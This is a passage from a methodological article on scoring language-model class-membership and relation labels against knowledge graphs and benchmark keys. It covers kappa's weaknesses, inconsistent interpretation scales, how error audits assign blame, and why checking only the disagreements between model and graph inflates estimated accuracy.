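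The sample therefore has to resemble the population the result is meant to describe. Several papers on kappa recommend balanced samples, which Erdmann and colleagues call a mistake. Allen and Groth's sample was balanced, so their kappa of 0.66 describes a collection in which half of the entities are members. If GPT-4 kept its recall of 0.775 and its specificity of 0.885 on a collection in which Wikidata lists 10% of the entities as members, its kappa would be 0.49. At 1%, its kappa would be 0.10, although its accuracy would be 0.88, up from 0.83 on the balanced sample. The drop in kappa would probably be smaller in a search through a whole graph, because most non-members would be easier to reject than the ones Allen and Groth took from each superclass. Even so, nobody should expect the same model to reach a kappa of 0.66 there.

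Kappa is also unstable when members are rare. Erdmann and colleagues cite an example in which two raters label 100 subjects and changing one label lowers kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens, for instance, if both raters said yes to the same two subjects and one rater then changes a yes to a no.

Critics have proposed several replacements. Applied to the 1,000 entities, they give very different impressions of the same 20 disagreements:

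| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Chance agreement from each labeller's own share of yes answers | 0.79 |
| Uniform kappa | Chance agreement fixed at 0.5 for two categories | 0.96 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Chance agreement that shrinks as one category becomes rare | 0.98 |
| Specific agreement, yes | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 |
| Specific agreement, no | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.99 |

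Erdmann and colleagues suggest the uniform version of kappa for rare categories. With two categories it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it removes the paradox by returning to a rescaled accuracy. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* recommends AC1 because it is less sensitive to prevalence. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* argues for specific agreement, which gives separate figures for positive and negative ratings. Specific agreement seems the most useful choice for a knowledge graph, because it shows that the weak point is the list of members. The positive figure is the same as F1, so an evaluator who already reports F1 needs to add only the negative one.

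Erdmann and colleagues advise against using kappa at all if the true classes are known, and recommend sensitivity and specificity instead. An evaluator with only a graph can't fully follow that advice, because the graph's false labels distort both measures.

### Kappa treats the model and the graph alike

Kappa is the same whether the evaluator scores the model against the graph or the graph against the model, because swapping the two labellers doesn't change any term in the formula. It therefore can't show which of the two is wrong. Cohen designed it for situations like this, where typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments" (quoted in McHugh, *Interrater reliability*, 2012). Allen and Groth make a stronger assumption when they take the graph as ground truth, but this doesn't affect the calculation.

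In the ten-bridge example, the model agrees with seven of the ten labels on a balanced sample, so kappa is 0.40. Kappa is the same whether the false label is on bridge F, which makes the model's true accuracy 0.80, or on bridge J, which makes it 0.60.

McHugh nevertheless treats agreement as a measure of correct data. In an example where two raters agree on eight of ten items, McHugh concludes that 20% of the data are erroneous. One of the raters must be wrong on each of the two disputed items, but both could also be wrong on any of the other eight, and their agreement would not show it.

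Shared errors raise kappa just as they raise measured accuracy. The previous section compared a model that was wrong on 4% of cases, none of them shared with the graph, with a model that was wrong on 8%, most of them shared. If half of the labels are yes, the first model has a kappa of 0.72 with the graph and the second has 0.88. A perfect model would have a kappa of 0.80, and a model that copied the graph's labels would have a kappa of 1.

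Kappa's chance correction does not protect against shared errors. It removes the agreement expected if the labellers' answers were unrelated, but shared errors arise because the answers have a common source, such as the same mistaken Wikipedia article. Thompson and Walter argue that kappa can, in some circumstances, indicate validity as well as reliability, though they warn about cases where the errors of the two measurements are not independent.

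### Kappa on the disagreements alone

In their audit of GPT-4's 213 disagreements, Allen and Groth also used kappa to compare the human adjudicator's decisions with the graph's labels and with the model's answers. For Wikidata, they report "fair agreement" between the human and the graph (0.243) and no agreement between the human and the model (−0.241). For CaLiGraph, they report "slight agreement" between the human and the model (0.198) and none between the human and the graph (−0.295).

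These look like four findings, but there are only two, because on this set of cases each kappa determines the sign of the other. The model and the graph give opposite answers every time, so whenever the human agrees with one, the human disagrees with the other. Let x be the share of the disagreements in which the human sides with the graph, and e the chance agreement between human and graph. The human then sides with the model in the remaining 1 − x, and the chance agreement between human and model is 1 − e. Putting these values into the formula gives:

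- human–graph kappa = (x − e) / (1 − e)
- human–model kappa = ((1 − x) − (1 − e)) / (1 − (1 − e)) = −(x − e) / e

Combining the two gives:

human–model kappa = −(human–graph kappa) × (1 − e) / e

The two kappa values have opposite signs unless both are zero. A positive kappa between the human and Wikidata therefore guaranteed the result of "no agreement" with the model on Wikidata, so that result is not evidence that the model did badly.

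The same equations make it possible to work backwards from the published pairs to the human's decisions. The ratio of the two kappas gives e, and e then gives x:

| | Wikidata | CaLiGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 136 | 77 |
| Human–graph kappa | 0.243 | −0.295 |
| Human–model kappa | −0.241 | 0.198 |
| Chance agreement of human and graph (e) | 0.502 | 0.598 |
| Share of cases decided for the graph (x) | 0.623 | 0.480 |
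| Cases decided for the graph | about 85 | about 37 |
| Cases decided for the model | about 51 | about 40 |

The last four figures in each column are reconstructed from numbers rounded to three decimals; Allen and Groth do not report them. For CaLiGraph, a split of 37 to 40 reproduces both published kappas. For Wikidata, no whole number of cases out of 136 reproduces both exactly, so the count of 85 could be slightly off.

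On CaLiGraph, the human sided with the model 40 times and with the graph 37 times, almost a tie. The kappas of 0.198 with the model and −0.295 with the graph make it look like a clear preference. They are this far from zero, and differ in size, because of how the human's yes answers were distributed. The human said yes for all 27 unlisted entities and for 37 of the 50 listed ones. Kappa with the graph is negative because the human said yes more often for entities the graph did not list.

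Kappa could even be higher for the side the human agreed with less often. Suppose the human had again said yes for all 27 unlisted entities, but for 42 of the 50 listed ones. The human would then have agreed with the graph in 42 of 77 cases, yet kappa would be −0.19 with the graph and 0.12 with the model. Counting the decisions for each side, split into false positives and false negatives, avoids this problem and needs no chance correction.

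### Four scales for one number

Allen and Groth describe the kappa of 0.660 between GPT-4 and Wikidata as "moderate agreement". It would be "substantial" on the most familiar scale, which comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They call the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks to keep the wording consistent when discussing one example, in which two neurologists classified the same patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis.

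McHugh proposes a stricter scale for health research, on which 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate" and anything lower is inadequate. Bland reproduces an adaptation of Landis and Koch's scale by Altman, and Erdmann and colleagues cite another by Fleiss and colleagues. The four scales describe Allen and Groth's positive values for GPT-4 and for the human adjudicator as follows:

| Scale | 0.788 (GPT-4 and CaLiGraph) | 0.660 (GPT-4 and Wikidata) | 0.243 (human and Wikidata) | 0.198 (human and GPT-4, CaLiGraph) |
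|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | substantial | substantial | fair | slight |
| Altman | good | good | fair | poor |
| Fleiss and colleagues | excellent | fair to good | poor | poor |
| McHugh | moderate | moderate | minimal | none |

Allen and Groth call a kappa of 0.660 "moderate", which matches McHugh's scale, but their "fair" and "slight" match Landis and Koch's. On McHugh's scale, the values they call "fair" and "slight" would be "minimal" and "none". On Landis and Koch's, the two higher values would be "substantial". Mixing the scales makes the model's agreement with the graphs sound closer to the human's than it would on either scale alone.

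McHugh supports the stricter bands by squaring kappa to estimate how much of the data is reliable, as statisticians square a correlation to find how much variation it explains. For kappas between 0.60 and 0.79, this gives 35% to 63%. The squared value doesn't work as an error rate. On the balanced Wikidata sample, a kappa of 0.66 means that 83% of GPT-4's answers match the labels, while 0.66 squared is 0.44.

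Labels for kappa values, such as "moderate", don't carry over to other agreement statistics. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports a pair of clinicians whose ratings of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. It applies Landis and Koch's labels to both values, so the same ratings show "moderate" agreement by kappa and "substantial" agreement by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes this use of the scale as inappropriate because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

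Bland says that how large kappa should be depends on what the assessment is for. A team that wants to add a model's labels to its own data can learn more from the 90 listed members that GPT-4 rejected and the 46 unlisted entities that it accepted than from any of the four adjectives.

### Agreement between people, and whether it limits a model's score

Kappa is more useful for measuring agreement between several people who label the same entities independently. A high value shows that they apply the class definition in much the same way, so the results depend little on who does the labelling. A low value may mean that the definition is vague, that the descriptions contain too little information or that some annotators are careless. Allen and Groth had only one adjudicator, so this kind of agreement can't be calculated for their experiment.

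Researchers sometimes treat agreement between humans as a ceiling for models, so if two experts reach a kappa of only 0.64, they don't expect a model to score higher. They have a good reason, since even a perfect model loses a point for each mistake made by the person who supplied the reference labels. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* (Omurtag and Fenton, 2012) shows that, for medical tests, unreliable interpreters and an imperfect reference usually make measured accuracy lower than true accuracy. The argument is stronger when the classes are vague, because no model can match every expert if the experts disagree about who counts as a scientist.

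But the ceiling for a perfect model is higher than the agreement between two people, because two people both make mistakes and a perfect model makes none. Bland gives a formula for the kappa between two observers who are each right with probability q, whatever the true class, when a share p of the cases are truly positive:

κ = p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² + p(1 − p))

If half of the cases are positive, this simplifies to (2q − 1)². A perfect model agrees with one such observer in a share q of the cases, so its kappa is 2q − 1, the square root of the value between the two observers. It does better still if the reference is the majority vote of three people:

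| Each annotator is right on | Kappa between two annotators | Perfect model against one annotator | Perfect model against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

These figures assume that everyone's errors are independent. If two annotators have a kappa of 0.64 with each other and a model has a kappa of 0.75 with one of them, the model may be more accurate than either annotator. It may instead have learned the habits of the annotator who supplied the labels, which could raise its kappa as high as 1, and kappa alone can't show which explanation is right.

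Even when errors in the reference limit the measured score, an evaluator can estimate how accurate the test really is. Omurtag and Fenton use the kappa between interpreters to estimate how often each is right, and then correct the measured accuracy of the test. They applied the method to brain-wave recordings (EEGs) of emergency patients. Specialists with full access to the patient's medical information first read each recording, and their reading served as the reference. Other specialists then read it without that information. If the reference was perfect apart from the readers' errors, the blind reading had an estimated specificity of 64%. If the reference detected only 90% of the abnormal cases and had a specificity of 98%, the estimate rose to 81%.

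The correction depends on what the evaluator assumes about the reference, and it is valid only if annotators make their errors independently. Annotators who read the same misleading description will agree on the wrong label. Their high kappa would then make them look more accurate than they are, and the corrected score would also be wrong.

Agreement between annotators usually doesn't show the highest kappa a model can reach against a knowledge graph, because the annotators did not produce the graph's labels. Two experts might agree on every bridge in a sample, but a perfect model would still score a kappa below 1 if the graph had omitted one of the suspension bridges.

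## How an error audit divides the blame

An error audit examines cases one by one to determine whether the model or the reference data was wrong, which F1 and kappa cannot show. Allen and Groth audited GPT-4's 213 disagreements with the graph using one adjudicator and the descriptions the model had received. A more careful audit needs more steps, and the best examples come from neighbouring fields, where the reference labels are exam answers or annotators' choices instead of graph entries.

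### From stored answers to verdicts

The auditors first save the model's answers, the prompts and settings, and the copy of the graph that supplied the labels. If they ran the model again halfway through, a better score could come from new answers as well as from corrected labels. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight cybersecurity tests, distinguishes "re-scoring" stored answers from "re-generation" of new ones, and only re-scoring isolates the effect of a change in the marking.

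Stored answers also show whether the scoring program read them properly. One of the eight tests, SecEval, limited each answer to five tokens (the word fragments that models produce), but the service running GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests returned an error message. The scoring program searched these messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

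Next, the auditors can review every disagreement, or draw a random sample from each kind and weight the results by how common that kind is. If several models were run on the same test set, the auditors can start with the cases where most of them disagree with the label. This finds false labels faster, but the sample no longer represents the whole test set. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, look for the classes with the weakest scores and the pairs that a model confuses most often, then read five to ten documents for each pattern. This is enough to spot a faulty definition but not to estimate how many errors it causes.

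The adjudicators should not know which answer came from the model, because people who trust the graph or built the classifier may favour one side. In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) showed their annotators the original label, the labels that models had predicted and other plausible ones, listed alphabetically with "no relation" at the end and without their sources. The lexicographers in the lexEN review of word senses also chose without knowing the existing label.

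Hiding the source is harder with yes-or-no answers. If every case is a disagreement, an adjudicator who sees the graph's label also knows the model's answer. The adjudicator should therefore decide using only the entity, the class definition and the evidence, before seeing either answer. The model's rationale should also stay hidden until then, because it would reveal the model's answer and give reasons for it.

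Adjudicators also need evidence that the model did not have, because with only the model's input they can check its conclusion but not the input itself. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with web search as their adjudicator and restricted it to approved sources, ranking official databases and technical standards above vendors' advisories. One question concerned the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key gave 60 bytes, and most models answered 52. Under the standard that defines the format, the total length is the header plus the data, so 52 was correct.

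Good sources can still conflict. For one software flaw, the US vulnerability database gives two official assessments, one rating the threat to confidentiality and integrity as high and the other as none. The adjudicator preferred the second because the description of the flaw mentioned only a denial of service. Knowledge graphs add another problem, because the obvious source to check may be the one the graph was built from. If CaLiGraph copied a mistake from Wikipedia, checking it against Wikipedia would make the mistake look correct.

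At least two adjudicators should judge each case independently, because the result can depend on how strict a single adjudicator is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people marked the better one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 450 flagged pairs and confirmed 191 label errors. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38, about a fifth of Gemini's count. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

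Finally, adjudicators need the option of leaving a case undecided. Berriche and colleagues' adjudicator checked 998 disputed questions and found the key right on 653, the key wrong and the models right on 238, and both wrong on 16. The other 91 were left undecided. The key was wrong on between 25% and 35% of these questions, depending on the undecided cases. A forced choice would have hidden this uncertainty. When a correction is doubtful, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping both the old and new labels, with the reason for the change, so that others can reverse it.

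### Assigning a cause

After gathering the evidence, the adjudicators determine the cause of each disagreement. Tai and Li use a fixed sequence of questions with four possible outcomes: a model error, a problem with the label, a defect in the written definition, or an issue that nobody can settle without a new rule. The sequence below adapts theirs to class membership and divides model errors further. The adjudicators stop at the first question whose answer identifies a cause.

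1. Did the scoring program record the answer that the model gave? If not, the scoring is at fault.
2. Does the definition settle the case once all the facts are known? If the label and the model's answer follow from two reasonable readings, the cause is a difference in meaning.
3. Is the label false under the definition? If so, the cause is a reference error, either a missing membership or a false one. If the evidence is too thin to tell, the case stays undecided.
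4. If the label is true, the model was wrong. Did the description contain the facts it needed? If not, the cause is insufficient input.
5. Does the model's rationale rely on a fact that the description lacks or contradicts? If so, the cause is hallucination.
6. Did the model have the facts right but apply a different test from the one in the definition? If so, it misread the definition.

Some errors fit none of these, such as a "no" that contradicts the model's own rationale, and need a category of their own.

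Auditors ask what a class means before they ask whether a label is correct, because a label can't be false until the class has a definition. Metalinguistic disagreements belong under the first question. Even when the definition is debatable, similar cases with different labels can show that some of the labels are wrong. In a set of news reports on political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li found near-identical accounts of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Some were labeled as attacks on civilians and others as attacks on militants, so at least some of the labels had to be wrong, whichever reading was correct. Auditors can look for the same inconsistency in a knowledge graph by comparing how it classifies similar entities.

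The answers to the last two questions are the least reliable because they depend on the model's rationale, which may not reflect how it reached its decision. Tai and Li treat rationales only as supplementary information. Rerunning the model gives better evidence, as long as the auditors keep the new results apart from the audited scores. They can add a missing fact to the description or clarify the definition, and see whether the model's answer changes. They can also replace the class name with a code such as "L001", as Tai and Li did, to test whether the model relies on the name.

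In the Pakistani data, the original definition of "other" was little more than an instruction to annotators to use it when nothing else fitted. Tai and Li rewrote it and tightened the definition of "assassination". Llama 3.3's F1 for "other" then rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on 1,045 new reports, so some of its apparent misreadings had come from poor wording. The best wording can also differ between models. In a second dataset, a clarification written to fix Gemma 4's errors raised Gemma's F1 for one class by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

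A case can have two causes. Suppose a graph wrongly lists someone as a rugby player and the description contains only a name. A model told to answer "no" when in doubt will be right only because "no" is its default. The sequence stops at "reference error", but an adjudicator using Allen and Groth's form could equally choose "missing data". Recording whether the graph or the model was right in one column and what the description lacked in another would preserve both facts.

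### One rugby player, six possible verdicts

GPT-4 classed Iosif Nemes as a Romania international rugby union player, but CaLiGraph did not. Allen and Groth's adjudicator attributed the disagreement to a missing relation in CaLiGraph. Different evidence would have led to different verdicts, as the table illustrates with invented findings about Nemes. It assumes that the definition reads "a rugby union player who has represented Romania" and that the scoring program recorded GPT-4's "yes" correctly in every row.

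| What the adjudicators find | Deciding question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Match reports name him in Romania's team | 3 | Reference error (missing membership) |
| He was in the squad but never played | 2 | Difference in meaning |
| No source shows whether he played for Romania | 3 | Undecided |
| He played only for clubs, and the description gives just his name | 4 | Insufficient input |
| He played only for clubs, the description says so, and the rationale mentions a match for Romania | 5 | Hallucination |
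| He played only for clubs, and the rationale counts a club match abroad as representing Romania | 6 | Misread definition |

The fourth verdict puts too little blame on the model. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to answer "negative" when it lacked information, so a "yes" based on a bare name would also break that instruction. Insufficient input is therefore a poor explanation for a wrong "yes", though a good one for a wrong "no".

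The first verdict depends on evidence from outside the experiment. CaLiGraph's descriptions came from its own triples. If the graph had mixed up Nemes with a namesake who played for Romania, the description would repeat the mistake, and an adjudicator who read only the description would blame CaLiGraph for omitting a membership that did not exist.

### Correct facts missing from the Re-DocRED key

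In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (November 2026), Lin, Chen and colleagues examined how many of the facts that a benchmark marks as wrong are supported by its documents. They had language models extract facts from 500 documents in Re-DocRED, a collection whose answer key lists 17,284 facts across 96 relations. Precision against the key was 0.421 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.307 for GPT-4.1.

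Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged samples of the unmatched facts. For each extracting model, the samples included 150 facts with no counterpart in the key, 50 with a different relation and 50 with a different subject or object. Lin and colleagues weighted the results by the size of each group.

| | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts compared with the key | 8,696 | 8,440 |
| Facts marked wrong | 5,039 | 5,850 |
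| Of these, supported by the document but missing from the key | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 16% to 25% | 12% to 20% |
| Of these, convention mismatches | 22.7% | 20.2% |
| Precision against the key | 0.421 | 0.307 |
| Precision if the missing facts count as correct | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Precision if the convention mismatches count as correct too | 0.67 | 0.56 |

For Qwen, 20.5% of 5,039 is about 1,033 facts. Adding them to the 3,657 that already matched gives 4,690 of 8,696, or 0.54. The last row is not in the paper. It applies the same calculation to the mismatches and is too generous, because some mismatches are the model's errors.

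A convention mismatch is a case where the model and the key express a connection differently. For example, GPT-4.1 often used Wikidata's relation for a location where the key used the one for an administrative territory. Some of these choices only depart from the dataset's conventions, while others are also wrong by Wikidata's definitions, so adding 22.7% to 20.5% would not give the share of Qwen's "wrong" facts that were the key's fault. The judges also agreed only moderately about relations, with kappas of 0.451 for Qwen's facts and 0.390 for GPT-4.1's.

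No person checked the judges' decisions. A third model, GPT-6 Astra, gave corrected precisions of 0.544 and 0.403, close to the other judges' results. But the three language models could all tend to accept facts that a document merely suggests.

Lin and colleagues also rescored the facts against Re²-DocRED, a later revision of the key, and precision rose only to 0.426 and 0.311. This small rise is weak evidence against the judges, because the revision added facts only for pairs of entities that the key already connected. It included none of the 2,467 Qwen facts and 3,014 GPT-4.1 facts that had no counterpart in the original key. Human reviewers would have to read a sample of those facts to determine whether the judges were right to accept some of them.

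The scores also depend on how the program matched names. The precision figures leave out the 14.4% of Qwen's facts and 15.5% of GPT-4.1's whose entities the program could not match to the key. Counting all of these facts as wrong would lower precision to 0.360 for Qwen and 0.259 for GPT-4.1.

The judges reviewed a separate sample of cases where the model and the key linked the same name to different entries in a knowledge base. They considered the key's link wrong in 65.0% of Qwen's cases and 63.3% of GPT-4.1's. They agreed with each other much more closely on these cases, with kappas of 0.87 and 0.91, presumably because it is usually easier to tell which person or place a text means than which of two similar relations fits. When Lin and colleagues combined the facts from all the documents into one graph, 28% to 29% of the wrong facts had more than one faulty part, usually a wrong link plus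 another mistake.

### TACRED and its two corrections

Researchers had the same problem years earlier with TACRED, a set of about 106,000 sentences for testing programs that identify how two people, organisations or other things are related. Crowd workers labelled each sentence with one of 41 relations or "no relation". The dataset's creators checked 300 random sentences in 2017 and found 93.3% of the labels correct. By 2020, the best systems had reached an F1 of only about 71.5, and it was unclear whether the score was low because of errors in the models or in the labels.

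Alt and colleagues ran 49 models and selected the sentences in the development and test sets that at least half of the models got wrong, about 5,000 in all. Two annotators with training in linguistics relabelled each sentence, and a third settled their differences. They changed the labels of 49.9% of the 1,923 selected sentences that came from the test set. The original crowd workers had, for example, recorded Havana as the home of a man who "was arrested at the Havana airport". They had also missed a family relation in a sentence that called one man the cousin of another.

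The models' average F1 rose from 62.1 to 70.1 on the corrected test set, so false labels accounted for 8 of the 38 points between the average model and a perfect score.

For *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel the entire TACRED dataset. The new labels differed from the old ones in 23.9% of the sentences, and the paper calls these old labels incorrect. Three quarters of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation. The average F1 of three models rose by 14.3 points.

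Only part of that gain comes from correcting mistakes. Stoica and colleagues also changed some definitions. For instance, the relation for the city of an organisation's headquarters became one for any city where the organisation has a branch, so a sentence could get a new label even if its old one was right under the old definition. They also removed nearly 14,000 sentences that were too ambiguous and retrained the models on the new labels.

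Another comparison in the same paper, limited to relations whose definitions stayed the same, separates some of these effects. Models trained on the old labels gained 2.2 to 3.9 points when tested on the new ones, while retrained models gained 5.3 to 9.9 points. The smaller gains are the better estimate of how much false test labels had lowered the scores, though they still include the effect of removing ambiguous sentences. Measuring the effect of false labels requires keeping the trained models and the definitions fixed.

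### What a control sample adds

A control sample consists of cases that the auditors did not select as suspicious. Mixing these cases with the suspicious ones keeps the adjudicators from assuming that every case is disputed. It also shows how often they reject a label that nobody had questioned.

As a control, Alt and colleagues took up to 20 sentences per relation from those that at least 39 of the 49 models had classified correctly. The annotators changed 38 of the 427 control labels in the test set, or 8.9%, compared with 49.9% of the difficult ones. Selecting sentences by the models' errors was therefore an effective way to find false labels, but the easy sentences contained some too.

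The 8.9% does not apply to the unreviewed sentences as a whole, because the controls did not reflect the makeup of the test set. Of the 427 controls, 407 had a relation as their label, whereas 79% of the whole test set was labelled "no relation". The annotators changed none of the 20 controls labelled "no relation".

In the HH-RLHF audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro found fault with 31.5% of the flagged items and 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. More than half of the 31.5% rate would therefore have appeared without the flagging method, so that figure alone would overstate how well the method works. Because nobody knows the true labels, the sample can't show whether the high rate among random items means that the dataset has many bad labels or that Gemini rejects labels too easily.

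An audit can test its adjudicators by including controls, which are items with known answers. Stoica and colleagues labelled about 2,000 sentences by hand and used them for one in every five sentences shown to a crowd worker. They accepted answers only from workers who got more than 80% of these controls right, which excluded about 10% of the workers. Auditors of a class such as international rugby players could do the same with names from official team records.

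If the adjudicator is a language model, people can check a sample of its verdicts instead. In the cybersecurity audit, two annotators reviewed 50 verdicts. They confirmed 46, found two mistakes, and could not settle the other two from the cited evidence.

### Why the shares are not comparable

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller audit. Annotators had labelled sentences about the minimum wage as arguments for it, against it or neither. In a sample of 200 sentences, GPT-4o's labels differed from the annotators' in 31 cases and o3-mini's in 35. The researchers reviewed these cases and found that the model was right and the annotators wrong in 13 of the GPT-4o cases (41.9%) and 10 of the o3-mini cases (28.6%). Both labels were wrong in one GPT-4o case and four o3-mini cases.

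Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested Laya, a small model that sorts messages by choosing among fixed options. They had an independent language model relabel all 1,065 test messages, including those where Laya matched the reference. This second labeller disagreed with the reference on 37 messages (3.5%). About 15 of Laya's 140 errors (11%) were on these messages, and on about 12 of the 15, Laya had given the same answer as the second labeller. Language models wrote the messages and supplied both sets of labels, and no person decided which label was right, so the audit shows how often models disagree.

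| Audit | How the cases were chosen | Who judged | What fell on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Groth | All 213 disagreements between GPT-4 and two graphs | One of the authors | 41% of the disagreements |
| Alt and colleagues | 1,923 test sentences that at least half of 49 models got wrong | Two trained annotators, and a third for disputes | 49.9% of these labels changed (8.9% of controls) |
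| Stoica and colleagues | The whole dataset | Crowd workers who had passed a test | 23.9% of labels changed, partly because of new definitions |
| Pietroń and colleagues | All 46 sentences where either of two models disagreed with the annotators | The researchers | 41.9% of GPT-4o's disagreements, 28.6% of o3-mini's |
| Berriche and colleagues | 998 questions where at least half of the models gave the same answer against the key | GPT-5.4 with web search; people checked 50 verdicts | 23.8%, plus 1.6% where both were wrong |
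| Khan and Misri | All 1,065 test messages | One language model | 3.5% of labels disputed, 11% of the model's errors on disputed messages |
| Lin and colleagues | Samples of two models' "wrong" facts | Two language models, and a third as a check | 20.5% and 15.8% missing from the key |
| *First-Order In-Context Shapley* | 450 pairs flagged by a statistical score | Up to three language models | 31.5% of flagged items, 18.4% of random ones |

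The last column mixes shares of all labels with shares of disagreements, which can be very different for the same dataset. For yes-or-no labels, the reference's share of the disagreements follows from the disagreement identity. With m for the model's error rate, r for the share of false labels and s for the shared errors, it is:

(r − s) / (m + r − 2s)

Suppose that 5% of the reference labels are false and the model shares none of these errors. The reference then accounts for 25% of the disagreements if the model is wrong on 15% of the cases, 50% if it is wrong on 5%, and 83% if it is wrong on 1%. A high share may therefore mean that the model makes few errors, even if the reference is also accurate.

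The result also depends on how auditors select cases. Berriche and colleagues reviewed only questions on which many models gave the same rival answer, and 795 of the 1,140 questions that met this condition came from a single test. They warn against treating 23.8% as the error rate of the eight tests.

The audits also differ in which errors they attribute to the reference. The Re-DocRED figures include only omissions. Allen and Groth also count false memberships, and they have a separate category for inadequate descriptions, which most of the other audits lack. The Re-DocRED judges checked whether a document supported a fact, whereas the cybersecurity adjudicator checked whether official sources showed the answer to be true.

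The two shares in the minimum-wage audit, 41.9% and 28.6%, represent 13 and 10 annotation errors in the same 200 sentences. The counts are easier to compare than the shares, which make the difference look larger, because both counts come from the same set of cases.

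## Why checking only the disagreements misleads, and how to estimate the true error rates

If an audit checks only the cases where the model and the graph disagree, correcting the false labels it finds and recomputing the model's scores will usually overstate the model's accuracy. Cases where the model and the graph agree but are both wrong remain unchecked and still count as correct.

### Rescoring GPT-4 on Wikidata

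Allen and Groth did not recompute GPT-4's scores after their audit, but readers can do so from the published counts. On Wikidata, the adjudicator attributed 15 disagreements to missing relations and 33 to incorrect ones. Adding a missing relation turns a false positive into a true positive, and removing an incorrect one turns a false negative into a true negative.

| | Against Wikidata's labels | After changing 48 labels |
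|---|---|---|
| True positives | about 310 | about 325 |
| False positives | 46 | 31 |
| False negatives | 90 | 57 |
| True negatives | about 354 | about 387 |
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.66 | 0.78 |

If the adjudicator's verdicts are right, GPT-4 was wrong in the remaining 88 disagreements. It was also wrong wherever it matched a false label, and any such cases are among the 664 agreements. Write h for the number of these shared errors. Then:

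- true accuracy = (712 − h) / 800
- share of false labels = (48 + h) / 800

The true accuracy is 0.89 only if h is zero, and every shared error lowers it, so 0.89 is an upper bound. The corrected precision, recall and F1 are upper bounds for the same reason. The audit splits the 17% disagreement rate into 11% where only the model was wrong and 6% where only the label was wrong, but it doesn't measure the shared error rate.

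The audit can't even show whether the original score of 0.83 was too low. If 48 of the 664 agreements (7%) are shared errors, the true accuracy is still 0.83, and if more are, it is lower. In the TACRED audit, annotators changed 8.9% of the control labels, which most models had matched. Wikidata's rate may be quite different, but the same rate among the 664 agreements would put GPT-4's true accuracy at 0.82.

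The upper bound also depends on the 34 Wikidata cases that the adjudicator attributed to missing data. The calculation treats their labels as true, although the descriptions contained too little information to decide. If all 34 labels were false, the bound would rise to 0.93.

Corrections of this kind can only raise accuracy and F1, because each changed label turns a disagreement into an agreement and nobody re-examines the agreements. Even random verdicts would raise the scores. An adjudicator who tossed a coin for each of the 136 disagreements would side with GPT-4 about 68 times, giving a "corrected" accuracy of 0.915, higher than the 0.89 from the real audit.

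An audit of disagreements can still show which side made more errors, because shared errors add equally to both totals and don't change the difference between them. If the verdicts are right and the missing-data labels are true, GPT-4 made 40 more errors than Wikidata on these 800 cases (88 against 48), whatever the value of h. On CaLiGraph, the counts are nearly equal, with 38 for GPT-4 and 39 for the graph.

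### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They compare a new test with an established one, use a third test (the "resolver") wherever the two disagree, and then recompute the new test's scores. In the 1990s, many researchers used discrepant analysis to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. These tests could detect infections that the established method, growing the bacteria in a cell culture, missed. Similarly, a language model can find class members that are missing from a graph.

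Hadgu criticised the method in a 1996 *Lancet* paper, *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* then calculated that the method's estimates were usually too high, by an amount that depends on how accurate the tests are.

*Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) partly defends retesting only the specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. For chlamydia tests, it concludes that this method biases the estimated specificity only slightly, and generally less than using culture alone as the reference. The accuracy of the estimated sensitivity depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

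An invented example shows why. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 entities belong to a class and a knowledge graph lists 60 of them. A model accepts 90% of the members and rejects 98% of the non-members, and its errors are independent of the graph's. An adjudicator correctly rechecks every entity that the model accepts but the graph doesn't list, and nothing else. The table shows the expected results if the graph lists no non-members and if it lists nine.

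| | True value | Against the graph | After rechecking false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, no false members listed | 90% | 90% | 94% |
| Recall, nine false members listed | 90% | 79% | 86% |
| Specificity, either case | 98% | 94% | 98% |

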